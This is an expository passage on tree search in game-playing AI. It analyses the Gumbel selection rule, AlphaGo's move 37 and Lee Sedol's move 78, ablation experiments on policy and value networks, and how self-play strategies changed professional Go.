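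The program first draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. It adds this number to the logarithm of the move's prior and keeps the moves with the highest sums, which is equivalent to drawing several moves from the policy without replacement. *MiniZero* (2023), which compares programs of this family, calls this step the Gumbel-Top-k trick.

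Sequential halving then divides the simulations equally among the selected moves, drops the half with the lowest scores, and repeats this until one move is left. In the pseudocode of *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025), the score is

g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a))

where σ is an increasing function that puts values on a scale comparable with the logarithms. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) uses the method to design chemical plants and gives a schedule. Sixteen actions get 3 simulations each, the best eight get 6 more, the best four get 12 more, and the last two get 28 more. The whole search takes 200 simulations, and each finalist receives 49.

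An improbable move can be simulated early this way. Suppose move A has a prior of 98%, and each of 200 other moves, including B, has a prior of 0.01%. A single draw from the policy would select B one time in 10,000. But when the search draws sixteen different moves, A almost always takes one place and the other 200 compete for the remaining fifteen, so B is included about 7.5% of the time. When included, B receives at least three of the search's 200 simulations.

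Even after B is selected, its prior counts against it at every cut. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so if we ignore the random numbers, B beats A only if its advantage in σ(Q) is greater than 9.21. If σ simply multiplies values by a constant w, the gap in value must exceed 9.21/w. The results below are for the original two-move position, with both moves selected and their values accurately estimated.

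| Multiplier w | Value gap that offsets a prior of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of choosing B when its lead is 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.18 | 1.5% |
| 92 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 150 | 0.06 | 99.7% |

The prior has more influence on this choice than it does under PUCT. Grill and colleagues note that if the divergence in their problem ran the other way, as KL(y, P), the solution would be proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The Gumbel scores lead to the same form, with w in place of 1/λ. With λ = 1.25/√N as before, B would then need about 13,000 simulations to match A instead of 625, even with both values known. With a prior of one in a billion, it would need about 67,000. PUCT can take a very long time to try an improbable move, after which the prior has almost no effect, whereas the Gumbel rule may try the move early but continues to penalize it for its low prior.

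With the Gumbel rule, the chosen move is guaranteed to be, on average, at least as good as one drawn from the policy, even if the search examined only two moves. AlphaZero's search lacks this guarantee at small budgets, as *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) points out. The guarantee holds because the move with the highest g(a) + log P(a) is a random draw from the policy, and adding σ(Q) can change the winner only to a move with a higher Q, since the new winner had the lower sum before the addition. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the rule to design quantum circuits, states that the value estimates at the root must be accurate for this to hold. If they are not, the search still improves on the policy by the evaluator's scores, but the move it plays may be worse than the one the policy would have drawn.

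## AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 is remembered for AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 and Lee's move 78 in game 4. The AlphaGo team put the chance of a human playing each move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played move 37 despite that estimate and responded badly to move 78, so writers often cite the two moves as evidence that search can select a move the policy rates as unlikely, or that a policy's low rating can cause search to overlook an important move.

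### Move 37

In game 2, AlphaGo played Black and placed move 37 on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opposing stone towards the edge, giving the opponent territory there in exchange for influence in the centre. Players usually make a shoulder hit on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. On the fifth line it concedes more territory, and conventional teaching held that this was too much.

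Sina Tech's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) recounts that the live commentators were briefly speechless after move 37 and that some people suspected a bug, because by professional standards the move came close to giving Lee an advantage. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating in English, called it creative and unique. Lee took an unusually long time to respond.

Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, writes that move 37 "proved to be decisive" because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Lee resigned after move 211. But a strong player can win after an ordinary move, and nobody knows how the game would have gone if AlphaGo had played elsewhere. Lee said he had never felt ahead, while the professional An Younggil thought control had passed back and forth several times before the endgame.

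### What the figure of 1 in 10,000 measures

The AlphaGo team gave the 1 in 10,000 figure to Cade Metz, a journalist at Wired. Google also published it after the match, as the chance of the move "being played by a human". A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says it came from AlphaGo's own calculations. Google DeepMind writes on its current AlphaGo page that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". Leaving out the human changes the claim, because it sounds as if AlphaGo itself would almost never have played the move.

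In AlphaGo, such an estimate comes from the policy network trained on human games, and predicts how often strong KGS players, many of them amateurs, would choose the move in that position. The frequency has to be predicted because a position 36 moves into a game has usually never occurred before. There were about 325 empty points on the board, so a player choosing at random would pick the move about once in 325 tries. The network gave it a probability about 30 times lower than that.

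The 1 in 10,000 figure also applies to one particular move, so players make moves that unlikely much more often than once in 10,000 turns. If 100 of the legal moves in a typical position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human will play one of them 1% of the time. The five games of the match had 1,033 moves in all, and human players would make about ten such moves over that many turns. Most would be forgettable or bad. Moves 37 and 78 became famous because they were unlikely and also seemed to work.

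### Why the search played it anyway

If the match version took its priors from the human-trained network, as in the version Silver and colleagues describe, the search initially ranked move 37 near the bottom. Under the PUCT rule, a move with such a low prior may not get its first visit until after 10,000 simulations, or even millions. For AlphaGo to play move 37, the search then had to visit it more than any other move, which required a high average value.

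Half of each evaluation came from the rollout policy, which had learned from human positions, and half from the value network, which had learned from self-play. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) therefore concludes that the high value of move 37 must have come from the value network.

The conclusion may be right, but the argument for it has a gap. A rollout begins after move 37 has been played, so the rollout policy never has to choose the move and only plays out the rest of the game for both sides. Black may win more of these games if the stone helps even when both sides play crudely, but not if the stone helps only a player who can use it accurately a hundred moves later. The rollouts could therefore have favoured the move or counted against it.

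Bailey also reasons from the published description of the version that played Fan Hui. The later value network was trained on games that included search, so it is more likely to have learned the value of moves that humans rarely play, though this doesn't show that it had learned the value of this move.

The accounts of move 37 give only the estimated probability that a human would play it, without maps of the evaluations and visits like those that Silver and colleagues published for a position against Fan Hui. A log of the search would show how the credit divides between the value network and rollouts, and also how much the search itself contributed. If the value network scored the position after move 37 highly on its first evaluation, the search only had to reach the move once. If the first score was mediocre and the average rose as the tree grew, the search contributed much more, by applying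 the same network to later positions where Black's advantage was easier to detect.

Bailey also wonders whether AlphaGo might never have examined the move, which could have happened in a shorter search. However, PUCT doesn't draw moves at random from the prior, so the chance of a visit was not 1 in 10,000 per simulation.

### Could a policy have proposed it?

AlphaGo's policy network did propose move 37, though very weakly, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. People sometimes say that no policy would have proposed it, but the network's last layer, as Silver and colleagues describe it, gives a probability to every legal move. A program that always played the network's most probable move would never have chosen move 37, and one that drew its moves from the network's probabilities would have chosen it about once in 10,000 tries.

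AlphaGo's policy network weights the search toward some moves without ruling out the others. DeepMind's own summaries can obscure this. In January 2016, Google DeepMind wrote that the policy network narrows the search "to consider only the moves most likely to lead to a win", and Hassabis's 2026 essay similarly says that AlphaGo considered only the most fruitful paths. If the network had worked as a strict filter, it would have removed move 37.

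The player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says of move 37 that "no experienced human player would ever have played it" and that AlphaGo's decisions are free of the tradition and teaching of human play. The second statement fits AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, but not the 2016 program, whose policy and rollouts both came from human games. AlphaGo could estimate how rarely humans would play the move only because it was trained on their games.

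A policy trained differently might have given the move a much higher probability. AlphaGo Zero trains its policy to imitate its own searches, so if those searches often favoured fifth-line shoulder hits, the policy might come to rate them highly before any search begins.

Researchers could test whether a self-play policy would have proposed the move by running a later self-play engine on the position and recording the move's prior. A long search with the same engine would test whether the move was better than the alternatives. The engine might well give the move a high prior and still rank another one higher after the search. A network trained on recent human games would be a poor substitute for the original one, since players have adopted ideas from these programs since 2016. Without such tests, it remains a guess that a self-play policy would have proposed the move, and the professionals'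 praise is the main evidence that it was good.

### Move 78

Lee had lost the first three games and played White in game 4. He took territory along the edges and in the corners, left the centre to AlphaGo, and then invaded it, apparently to force a fight that would decide the game. Commentators had begun to think his position hopeless when he played move 78, a wedge between two black stones in the centre. Gu Li, a 9-dan professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all. Google gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as move 37.

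AlphaGo answered with a poor move 79, when its estimated chance of winning was about 70%. Lee followed up strongly at move 82. AlphaGo's estimate dropped sharply only around move 87, and the program then made a series of very bad moves, up to move 101. It resigned after move 180, when its estimate had fallen below the 20% threshold DeepMind had set for resigning.

David Ormerod, who analysed the games for the website Go Game Guru, considered the bad moves typical of programs that use Monte Carlo search. One likely reason is that AlphaGo counted only wins and losses, so a narrow loss scored no better than a heavy one. Once every sound move was rated a probable loss, a move that worked only if Lee overlooked an obvious answer could score slightly higher, particularly if the crude rollout policy sometimes failed to play that answer.

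Move 78 may not have been a winning move in itself. In June 2016 Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team who had placed the program's stones during the match, said in a talk at a Dutch university that the team had fixed the weakness and that the new version would answer the move accurately and keep Black's advantage. By that account, Lee won because AlphaGo replied badly to a difficult move.

### What went wrong at move 79

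Hassabis and Huang described different parts of the failure. During the game, Hassabis reported that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 and that the value network's output reflected it only around move 87. Huang attributed the failure mainly to the policy network, which had not guided the search to the right continuation after move 78. Ormerod, writing before any analysis from DeepMind was available, suspected that the search had cut away an important line because it looked irrelevant. AlphaGo actually keeps every legal move in the tree, but a line that gets almost no visits has almost no effect on the decision.

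The figure of 1 in 10,000 helps explain why AlphaGo had not prepared for move 78, because with so low a prior its earlier searches would have spent very little effort on that reply. But it can't explain the error at move 79. By then Lee's stone was on the board, the resulting position was the root of a new search, and the prior of move 78 no longer entered the formula. The relevant priors were now those of Black's possible answers and White's follow-ups, and neither Google's post nor Huang's explanation gives them. At most, the surprise meant that the new search began with little useful work left over from the old one.

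The 70% estimate doesn't identify the faulty component either. Suppose that after AlphaGo's move 79 White had two serious continuations, a harmless one that left Black with a 75% chance of winning and a strong one that left Black with a 20% chance.

| What went wrong | Visits to the strong line | Black's chance there, as estimated | Average over both lines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low prior hid the strong line | 10% | 20% (correct) | 69.5% |
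| Value network misjudged the strong line | 90% | 69% (too high) | 69.6% |

In the first case every evaluation is accurate, but the search spends most of its simulations on the harmless line. In the second it explores the strong line thoroughly, but the evaluations of the resulting positions are wrong. AlphaGo's estimated win probability would have been about 70% either way. Both faults could occur together, and each can make the other worse. For example, if the first evaluation of White's strong reply is too favourable to Black, the search is even less likely to return to that reply.

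The delay until move 87 fits both explanations, because the estimate would have become more accurate as the game went on, whichever component caused the error. As Lee and AlphaGo played more of the line, the search no longer had to find those moves itself, and the value network evaluated positions closer to the outcome.

Huang's statement that a corrected version answered properly doesn't show whether the policy or the value network was at fault, unless we know which parts the team had changed. A cleaner test would run the March 2016 program from the position after move 78, raising only the priors of the right answer and of White's strong replies. If AlphaGo then played correctly, the value network was good enough and the priors had misdirected the search. If it still went wrong, the evaluations would be the more likely cause. The available accounts are compatible with faults in both, and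 Huang's gives somewhat more reason to suspect the policy.

### Readings from 2026

In his essay for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis calls move 37 a "creative spark" and presents it as evidence that AlphaGo could go beyond imitating experts and find new strategies. But he writes that truly original invention would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, not only a new strategy within it. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, describe a 2023 talk in which he had already made this kind of distinction, dividing creativity into interpolation, extrapolation and invention. AlphaGo could not change the legal moves or the definition of a win, so its originality in move 37 lay entirely in which legal move it chose.

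Thore Graepel, a core member of the AlphaGo team, gives a different reading in an essay for MIT Technology Review in autumn 2026. According to the abstract under his byline in ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, move 37 came from a search that compared possible futures, though people often describe it as a product of machine intuition. Sina Tech's longer account of the argument says that AlphaGo would not have picked the move using only the intuition supplied by its policy network, but the search worked through the consequences and found that the move led to a better result. Graepel compares intuition and search to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2, and says that AlphaGo needed both.

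Graepel is right that the policy alone would almost never have played move 37. Crediting the move to search rather than intuition is still too simple, because the search had no independent way to evaluate a Go position. It counted visits and averaged evaluations from the value network and the rollouts. By Graepel's description, AlphaGo's networks supplied both the sense that a move is promising and the sense that a position is winning. For move 37, the second kind of intuition prevailed over the first. The search made this possible by applying the value network to positions that the policy rated improbable and accumulating the results. If the value network had also rated those positions poorly, a longer search would probably not have led AlphaGo to play the move.

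Graepel uses the case to criticize today's large language models. In his view, a model that writes out intermediate steps is still predicting one token after another, without an independent mechanism like AlphaGo's search. He also complains that these models keep no explicit, inspectable record of what they have considered, mix their knowledge with their reasoning, and often make up explanations afterwards. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, objected that all three complaints apply to people too. Graepel answered that people reason much better with pen and paper, and reason well only when they follow a scientific method. Duvenaud replied that language models with similar tools should then qualify too. Neither man's position depends on the details of move 37. Graepel has a stake in the argument, since he left Google DeepMind to start a company that builds reasoning systems.

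Budd and Scarfe argue that whether someone is reasoning depends on the process, not on the quality of the answer, since the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may see at once a move that a weaker player finds only by laborious analysis. A policy trained on the results of many searches might likewise play move 37 in a single pass, so nobody can infer from the move alone whether the system searched to find it.

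### How much two moves can establish

Move 37 shows that a system whose priors come from human play is not limited to playing as humans do, provided that AlphaGo's priors came from its human-trained network. The move had a prior of about 1 in 10,000, and the evaluations outweighed that prior within one move's thinking time.

Move 37 doesn't show how often the search overrules the policy's favourite move. AlphaGo made 517 moves in the match, and commentators singled out this one because it was striking. The search may have overruled the policy in a third of the other positions or hardly ever, and some of those departures may have been mistakes. To find out, one would have to select positions by a fixed rule, such as every position where AlphaGo played a move with a prior below 1%, and check whether the departures improved its play.

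AlphaGo might not choose move 37 again from the same position. Bailey points out that chance affects training, so two separately trained copies could value the position differently, and that the rollouts make even a single trained copy partly random. A researcher with the original program could have rerun the search a hundred times and reported how often it chose move 37.

The two moves together are also weak evidence of a gulf between human and machine play. *what was so great about move 37*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the move differs in kind from surprising moves by human experts, and mentions a notable game in which Lee used a broken ladder, a pattern usually associated with beginners. Move 78 is an even better example of a surprising human move. By Google's figures it was as improbable as move 37, and Lee found it during the game, against a program that examined far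 more positions than he could.

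## Experiments that remove or replace one component

Moves 37 and 78 are single cases. To learn what a component usually contributes, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or replace the component and have the altered program play many games. Nearly all ablations in board games report playing strength, measured in Elo points.

### What an Elo gap means

If one program's Elo rating is d points above another's, it should win a fraction of their games equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A gap of 200 points corresponds to 76% and a gap of 400 to 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies its odds of winning by ten.

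Ratings from different tournaments can't be compared directly, because a rating is meaningful only relative to the opponents played. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered one of their chess networks on the website Lichess, where it earned 2299 against other programs and 2895 against humans.

### AlphaGo with parts missing

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament among versions of AlphaGo that lacked one or more components. Each version had five seconds per move on the same hardware.

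| Source of priors | Evaluator | Elo |
|---|---|---:|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts only | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network only | 2177 |
| Pattern-based policy | Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Pattern-based policy | Value network only | 1655 |
| Pattern-based policy | Rollouts only | 1457 |
| Policy network, without search | None | 1517 |

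Removing the policy network lowers AlphaGo's Elo rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowers it by 713, and removing the value network lowers it by 474. These losses don't show that the policy matters most, because each depends on how much worse the substitute is than the component it replaces. The versions without the policy network still had priors from a small policy that matches local patterns of stones, and the version without the value network still had the rollouts to evaluate positions.

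The gain from adding an evaluator also depends on what else is in the program. Adding rollouts to the value network gains 713 points when the policy network supplies the priors, but only 422 when the pattern-based policy does. Adding the value network to rollouts gains less with the policy network (474 points) than with the pattern-based policy (620).

One result in the tournament doesn't fit the ratings. The policy network playing without search is rated 560 points below the search that used both evaluators and the pattern-based policy, so it should have won about 4% of their games. It won 48% (95% confidence interval 33% to 65%). A single rating can't show that a program does unusually well against one particular opponent.

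### Replacing AlphaGo's policy network

Silver and colleagues also tried different human-trained policy networks in AlphaGo while keeping the rest of the program, which is closer to the swap test than removing the network. One replacement was a larger network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's usual policy network when neither used search. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%, because it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 4.8, leaving much less time to search. A smaller, faster network won 36% without search and 53% with it.

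A worse policy network weakens play even when it runs at the same speed. A network that received only 4 of the usual 48 input features ran as fast as the original and won 25% of its games without search and 15% with it. Search did not make up for the poorer priors, at least not in the time AlphaGo had. Silver and colleagues give no margins of error, so the drop from 25% to 15% may be partly chance.

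In the best-known replacement experiment, Silver and colleagues swapped a policy trained on human moves for one trained by self-play. The self-play policy was the stronger player without search but provided worse priors for the search. They attribute this to the greater diversity of the moves people consider, but they don't report the size of the difference.

The selection rule makes this plausible. Suppose a self-play policy assigns 99% probability to its top move and 0.1% to the best move, while a human-trained policy assigns those moves 50% and 5%. If the search gives an unvisited move the same value as the top move, it first examines the best move after about 990 simulations with the self-play policy and about 10 with the human-trained one. A sharper policy wins more games when it plays without search, but in a search the policy only has to identify which moves are worth examining.

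The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. AlphaGo's value network learned from games played by the self-play policy, so the two may make the same mistakes, while a policy trained on human games would make different ones. Flattening the self-play policy's probabilities could distinguish between the explanations, because it would make the policy's candidate moves more diverse without changing their order. If the flattened policy performed as well as the human-trained one, lack of diversity was the problem.

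The self-play policy's games, by contrast, were better for training the value network. This is less surprising, because the result of a game between stronger players is usually a better guide to which side was ahead. Again, no figure is reported.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tried a partial replacement in NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures. They combined a large, accurate network with a small, fast one. When both had evaluated a position, the search averaged their values but took its priors from the large network alone. With computation split evenly between the networks, the pair reached 527 Elo, compared with at most 472 for the large network alone and 323 for the small one. The method uses separate weights for mixing values and mixing priors. Varying them could have shown which contribution mattered more, but Lan and colleagues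 kept both fixed.

### Networks with and without search

In the tournament that Silver and colleagues report, AlphaGo Zero's finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 210,000 against the version with search. That figure is extrapolated from chains of results against opponents of intermediate strength, so it is better read as showing that the raw network would practically never win than as a precise rate.

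Lan and colleagues take the gap as a hint that better training of the policy can't easily replace search. The gap doesn't measure how much policy and value each contribute, because removing the search also removes the value estimates. A program that simply plays the policy's most probable move never uses them. The raw network is still strong, with a rating within 100 points of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 GPUs.

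Ruoss and colleagues come closer to separating the contributions of policy and value in chess. They entered three forms of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in a tournament and tested them on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move in the sequence was correct.

| Program and measure | Policy only | Value only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
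| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

In both programs, the value network alone plays better than the policy alone, but the comparison gives it an advantage. To choose a move using only position values, a program has to evaluate the position after each legal move, about 30 in chess, while a policy runs once. "Value only" is therefore already a search one move deep. It also doesn't need a policy to propose moves, because the rules supply a short list of candidates.

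Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own search-free networks on positions labelled by the chess engine Stockfish. They used three training targets: the engine's best move, the value of the position, and the value of each legal move. Because Stockfish supplied all the labels, the networks differ in what they predict but share the same source of labels. The amount of data also differs, since about 530 million positions yield one best move and one position value each, but 15.3 billion move values, roughly 29 per position. A network trained on move values also learns how much worse the other moves are, which a best-move label doesn't show.

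Their largest network trained on move values had a tournament Elo of 2299, nearly the same as the 2292 of Leela's policy network. But it solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 88.6% for Leela's policy network, so networks with similar Elo can still play differently.

### A robot search with the value term set to zero

In a robotics study, *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search*, Neary, Younis and colleagues (2025) removed the value estimate from the selection rule. They started from a network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a bowl on a plate, and outputs robot movements. Their search uses PUCT with Q set to zero, so it distributes its visits roughly in proportion to the prior.

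At each point in the tree, the search draws ten short movements from a library of 2,000, favouring those close to the network's output. It simulates each movement, then runs the network from the resulting state. The search ends at the first simulated success, and the robot executes the movements that led to it. If the search finds no success within ten minutes, the attempt counts as a failure.

Neary and colleagues' breakdown by task covers five versions of the network, saved at different points in its fine-tuning and tested on 500 trials each. The averages over the five groups of tasks are as follows.

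| Fine-tuning steps | Network alone | With search |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 50,000 | 20.4% | 62.6% |
| 100,000 | 60.8% | 88.6% |
| 150,000 | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| 200,000 | 65.8% | 83.6% |

The largest gain was on a group of object-handling tasks, where search raised the success rate of the 50,000-step network from 6% to 73%. On tasks where the network alone never succeeded, search succeeded between 0% and 6% of the time. A prior without value estimates can therefore guide search very well, provided the network already does roughly the right thing some of the time.

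The experiment still included a check of whether the robot had completed the task, but the search had no way to judge half-finished attempts. The check was always correct because Neary and colleagues assumed a perfect simulator. In the terms used earlier, the prior controlled candidates and attention, and the success check controlled choice and standard.

The experiment also does not show how much the prior contributed, because there was no run with a uniform prior. Neary and colleagues argue that such a search would be hopeless, since 2,000 options at each of 100 steps give 2000¹⁰⁰ sequences. That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because many different sequences put a bowl on a plate, though random movements would probably not do it often. A more informative comparison would let the network retry in the simulator without the tree until it succeeded, which would show whether the tree adds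 anything to repeated attempts.

### Why the two components are not independent

All these experiments treat policy and value as separable, but training makes each depend on the other. The dependence is strongest in AlphaGo Zero, where earlier value estimates account for part of the raw network's 3,055 Elo. A value network's predictions are also valid only for play by a particular policy.

Suppose a chess position has one winning move, which the policy plays 10% of the time, and the player wins 95% of games after that move and 40% after the others. The correct value for this policy is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40, or about 46%. If someone replaces the policy with one that always plays the winning move, the correct value rises to 95%. The old value network will then underrate the position, even though its estimate was correct for the policy it was trained on.

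*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) compares a chess network's value for a position with the average of its values after each move, weighted by the policy. In puzzles where the policy misses the winning move, the value for the puzzle position agrees with the policy. That value can't independently check the policy, because it predicts results for a player who misses the win. A search does better by evaluating the position after the winning move.

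The link also affects where the value network is accurate. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, compared the values that AlphaZero programs learned for Connect Four with exact values from a solver. The errors tended to be larger in positions that came up less often in the programs' games, even though those positions are easier for a conventional solver. A replacement proposer that leads the search to unfamiliar positions may therefore make an unchanged evaluator less accurate.

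Policy and value are more closely tied when they share a network. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained separate and combined policy and value networks on the same AlphaGo Zero games. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but values more accurately, and the program gained about 600 Elo. They attribute part of the gain to speed, but more of it to the shared representation. Separating the components for an experiment would lose that benefit.

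### When policy and value disagree

A policy and a value function that are trained together can still contradict each other. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for such contradictions in AlphaZero networks for tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the researchers could check each value estimate against the true value.

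Grupen and colleagues checked every legal position in tic-tac-toe. The program played perfectly with search, but about 4% of its value estimates were close to the opposite of the truth, for example a confident prediction of a loss where the player could win. Errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, the policy chose the winning move while the value output predicted defeat. The researchers trace this to the loss function, which penalises errors in policy and value separately without requiring them to agree.

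Search hid these faults because, in such small games, it can often reach the end of the game, where the actual result replaces the network's estimate. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which presents the same line of work at greater length, adds that the policy also played imperfectly without search.

Grupen and colleagues searched the larger games for endgame positions with large value errors by forcing the program to play its lowest-rated move. They found 10,241 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. These counts don't measure how often such positions arise in normal play.

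The measure of disagreement between policy and value is less convincing than the value errors. Grupen and colleagues convert the values after each move into probabilities, in proportion to e^v, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy's probabilities to these. (Their formula uses the visit counts after search as the policy, so it doesn't strictly compare two outputs of the network.) The average was 1.41 in the 4×4 positions and 0.975 in the Connect Four positions. But the measure also counts a firm choice between equally good moves as disagreement. If four moves are equally good and the policy always plays the same one, the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39, even though the policy doesn't contradict the values.

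One result from Grupen and colleagues fits this objection. A tic-tac-toe program trained from random positions had almost no large value errors, yet its divergence was higher than the ordinary program's. They conclude that accurate values don't guarantee consistency with the policy, but the divergence could also have arisen because the policy strongly preferred one move where several were equally good. They also tested a training method that sometimes chose moves by value and added rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped positions where the value estimates were inconsistent. It reduced the divergence by 76% in the 4×4 positions and 56% in Connect Four. It also roughly halved the value errors, which is firmer evidence that it helped.

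### What a clean swap would require

A well-controlled swap experiment needs at least two policies and two value functions, tested in all four combinations. If the components came from two separately trained copies of AlphaGo Zero and both mixed pairs did worse than both original pairs, the cause would be a poor fit between the components rather than the quality of either one.

Using components that never trained together would be better still. In Connect Four, a policy could learn from human games and an evaluator from a solver's exact values. Experimenters could then replace either component with one of the same size and speed that was trained on different data.

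The search itself has to stay the same when a component is replaced. AlphaGo's slower policy network shows that equal time can mean very unequal numbers of simulations, so an experiment should report results at equal time and at equal numbers of simulations. DeepMind tuned the constants in AlphaGo Zero's selection rule to suit networks from its own training, which would put a replacement at a disadvantage, but retuning them for each pairing of policy and value changes something besides the component. Running the swap with and without retuning would show whether the conclusion depends on the tuning.

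The experiment should also record which moves the system chooses on a fixed set of positions at several search budgets. Suppose a new policy changes the chosen move in 12% of positions at 100 simulations and 4% at 10,000, while rerunning the original program changes it in 3%. The policy then has almost no influence on the chosen move at 10,000 simulations, regardless of any change in Elo rating. None of the experiments above reports how often the chosen move changed.

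## Strategies found by self-play and taken up by human players

The ablations compare finished programs, but during self-play training the policy keeps changing because it learns from search results that differ from its own predictions. After enough rounds, it can favour moves that the starting policy almost ruled out, and human players have since adopted some of these moves.

### How self-play leaves the starting policy behind

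In AlphaGo Zero, each round of training starts from the policy that the previous round improved, so small corrections add up. If a move starts with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and each round triples its odds, its probability reaches about 2.4% after five rounds and 66% after nine. Each search stays close to the policy it started from, but after nine rounds the most likely move is one that the first policy would almost never have played. The first round is the hardest because a short search may not visit such a move at all without the noise that training adds to the priors.

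The value estimates that lead the search to favor a move are trained on the results of finished games, which are scored by the rules of Go. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero choose the first 30 moves of each self-play game in proportion to their visit counts, so a move that gets 2% of the visits on the empty board opens about 500 of the 25,000 games in a round. If the network had overrated that move, losses in those games would lower the move's estimated value.

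The value estimates settle some games directly, because the program resigns when its estimated chance of winning is low enough. If it wrongly considered some kind of position lost, it could keep resigning there and never discover the mistake. DeepMind therefore had the program play 10% of the games to the end without resigning, and used them to keep the share of wrongly resigned games below 5%. Each new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best earlier network before it could generate training games. A network exactly as strong as the earlier one would pass this test about 2% of the time.

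### Corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero's training

A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner that gives both players a fair result. Silver and colleagues tracked which joseki AlphaGo Zero played as it trained. The program started from random moves and found five that human professionals use. This alone is fairly weak evidence, because the reported times mark when each sequence first appeared, and the program was playing about 68,000 games an hour.

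After 10 hours of training, the sequence the program played most often was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was a form of the 3-3 invasion that is also common among professionals. Later, the program played a new variation more often.

In a 3-3 invasion, a player places a stone diagonally inside an opponent's stone on the 4-4 point and takes the corner, while the opponent gains influence towards the centre. People knew the invasion long before AlphaGo, but they usually waited until other stones had reduced the value of that influence. Programs trained by self-play often invade within the first dozen or so moves, and professionals now do the same. The timing is new, and even a familiar move can be very improbable in an unfamiliar position. The record of AlphaGo Zero's favourite sequences doesn't show this change in timing.

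AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but the program learned them only much later in training. It still arrived at many of the corner sequences that people play without training on human games, most likely because the rules make those sequences good for both sides.

### What changed in professional play

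Go programs stronger than any professional became widely available in 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo to simulate 10,000 game patterns for each decision, and compared the win rate of the player's move with that of the program's choice. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

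The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. This move should come later as the database grows, but it came earlier after superhuman programs arrived.

The link between novelty and quality is weaker than the title suggests. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, novel moves gained 1.11 points and other moves gained 0.60, which left novel moves 0.09 points worse. Only one move per game counts as novel, so in a game of 60 moves their extra gain adds less than 0.01 to an average gain of about 0.6. Novelty could explain much of the improvement only if it led to positions in which players chose their later moves better, and the regression doesn't test this.

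In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, goes further and interprets the same data as showing that the programs have had a minimal effect on human performance. But the review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports a real effect. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites a study in which the gain in move quality levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

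The change is clearest in the corners. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The patterns that dominated before 2017 quickly fell out of use. The most common pattern of the later period had almost never appeared before, and its share rose to 18.7% shortly after the first public program was released.

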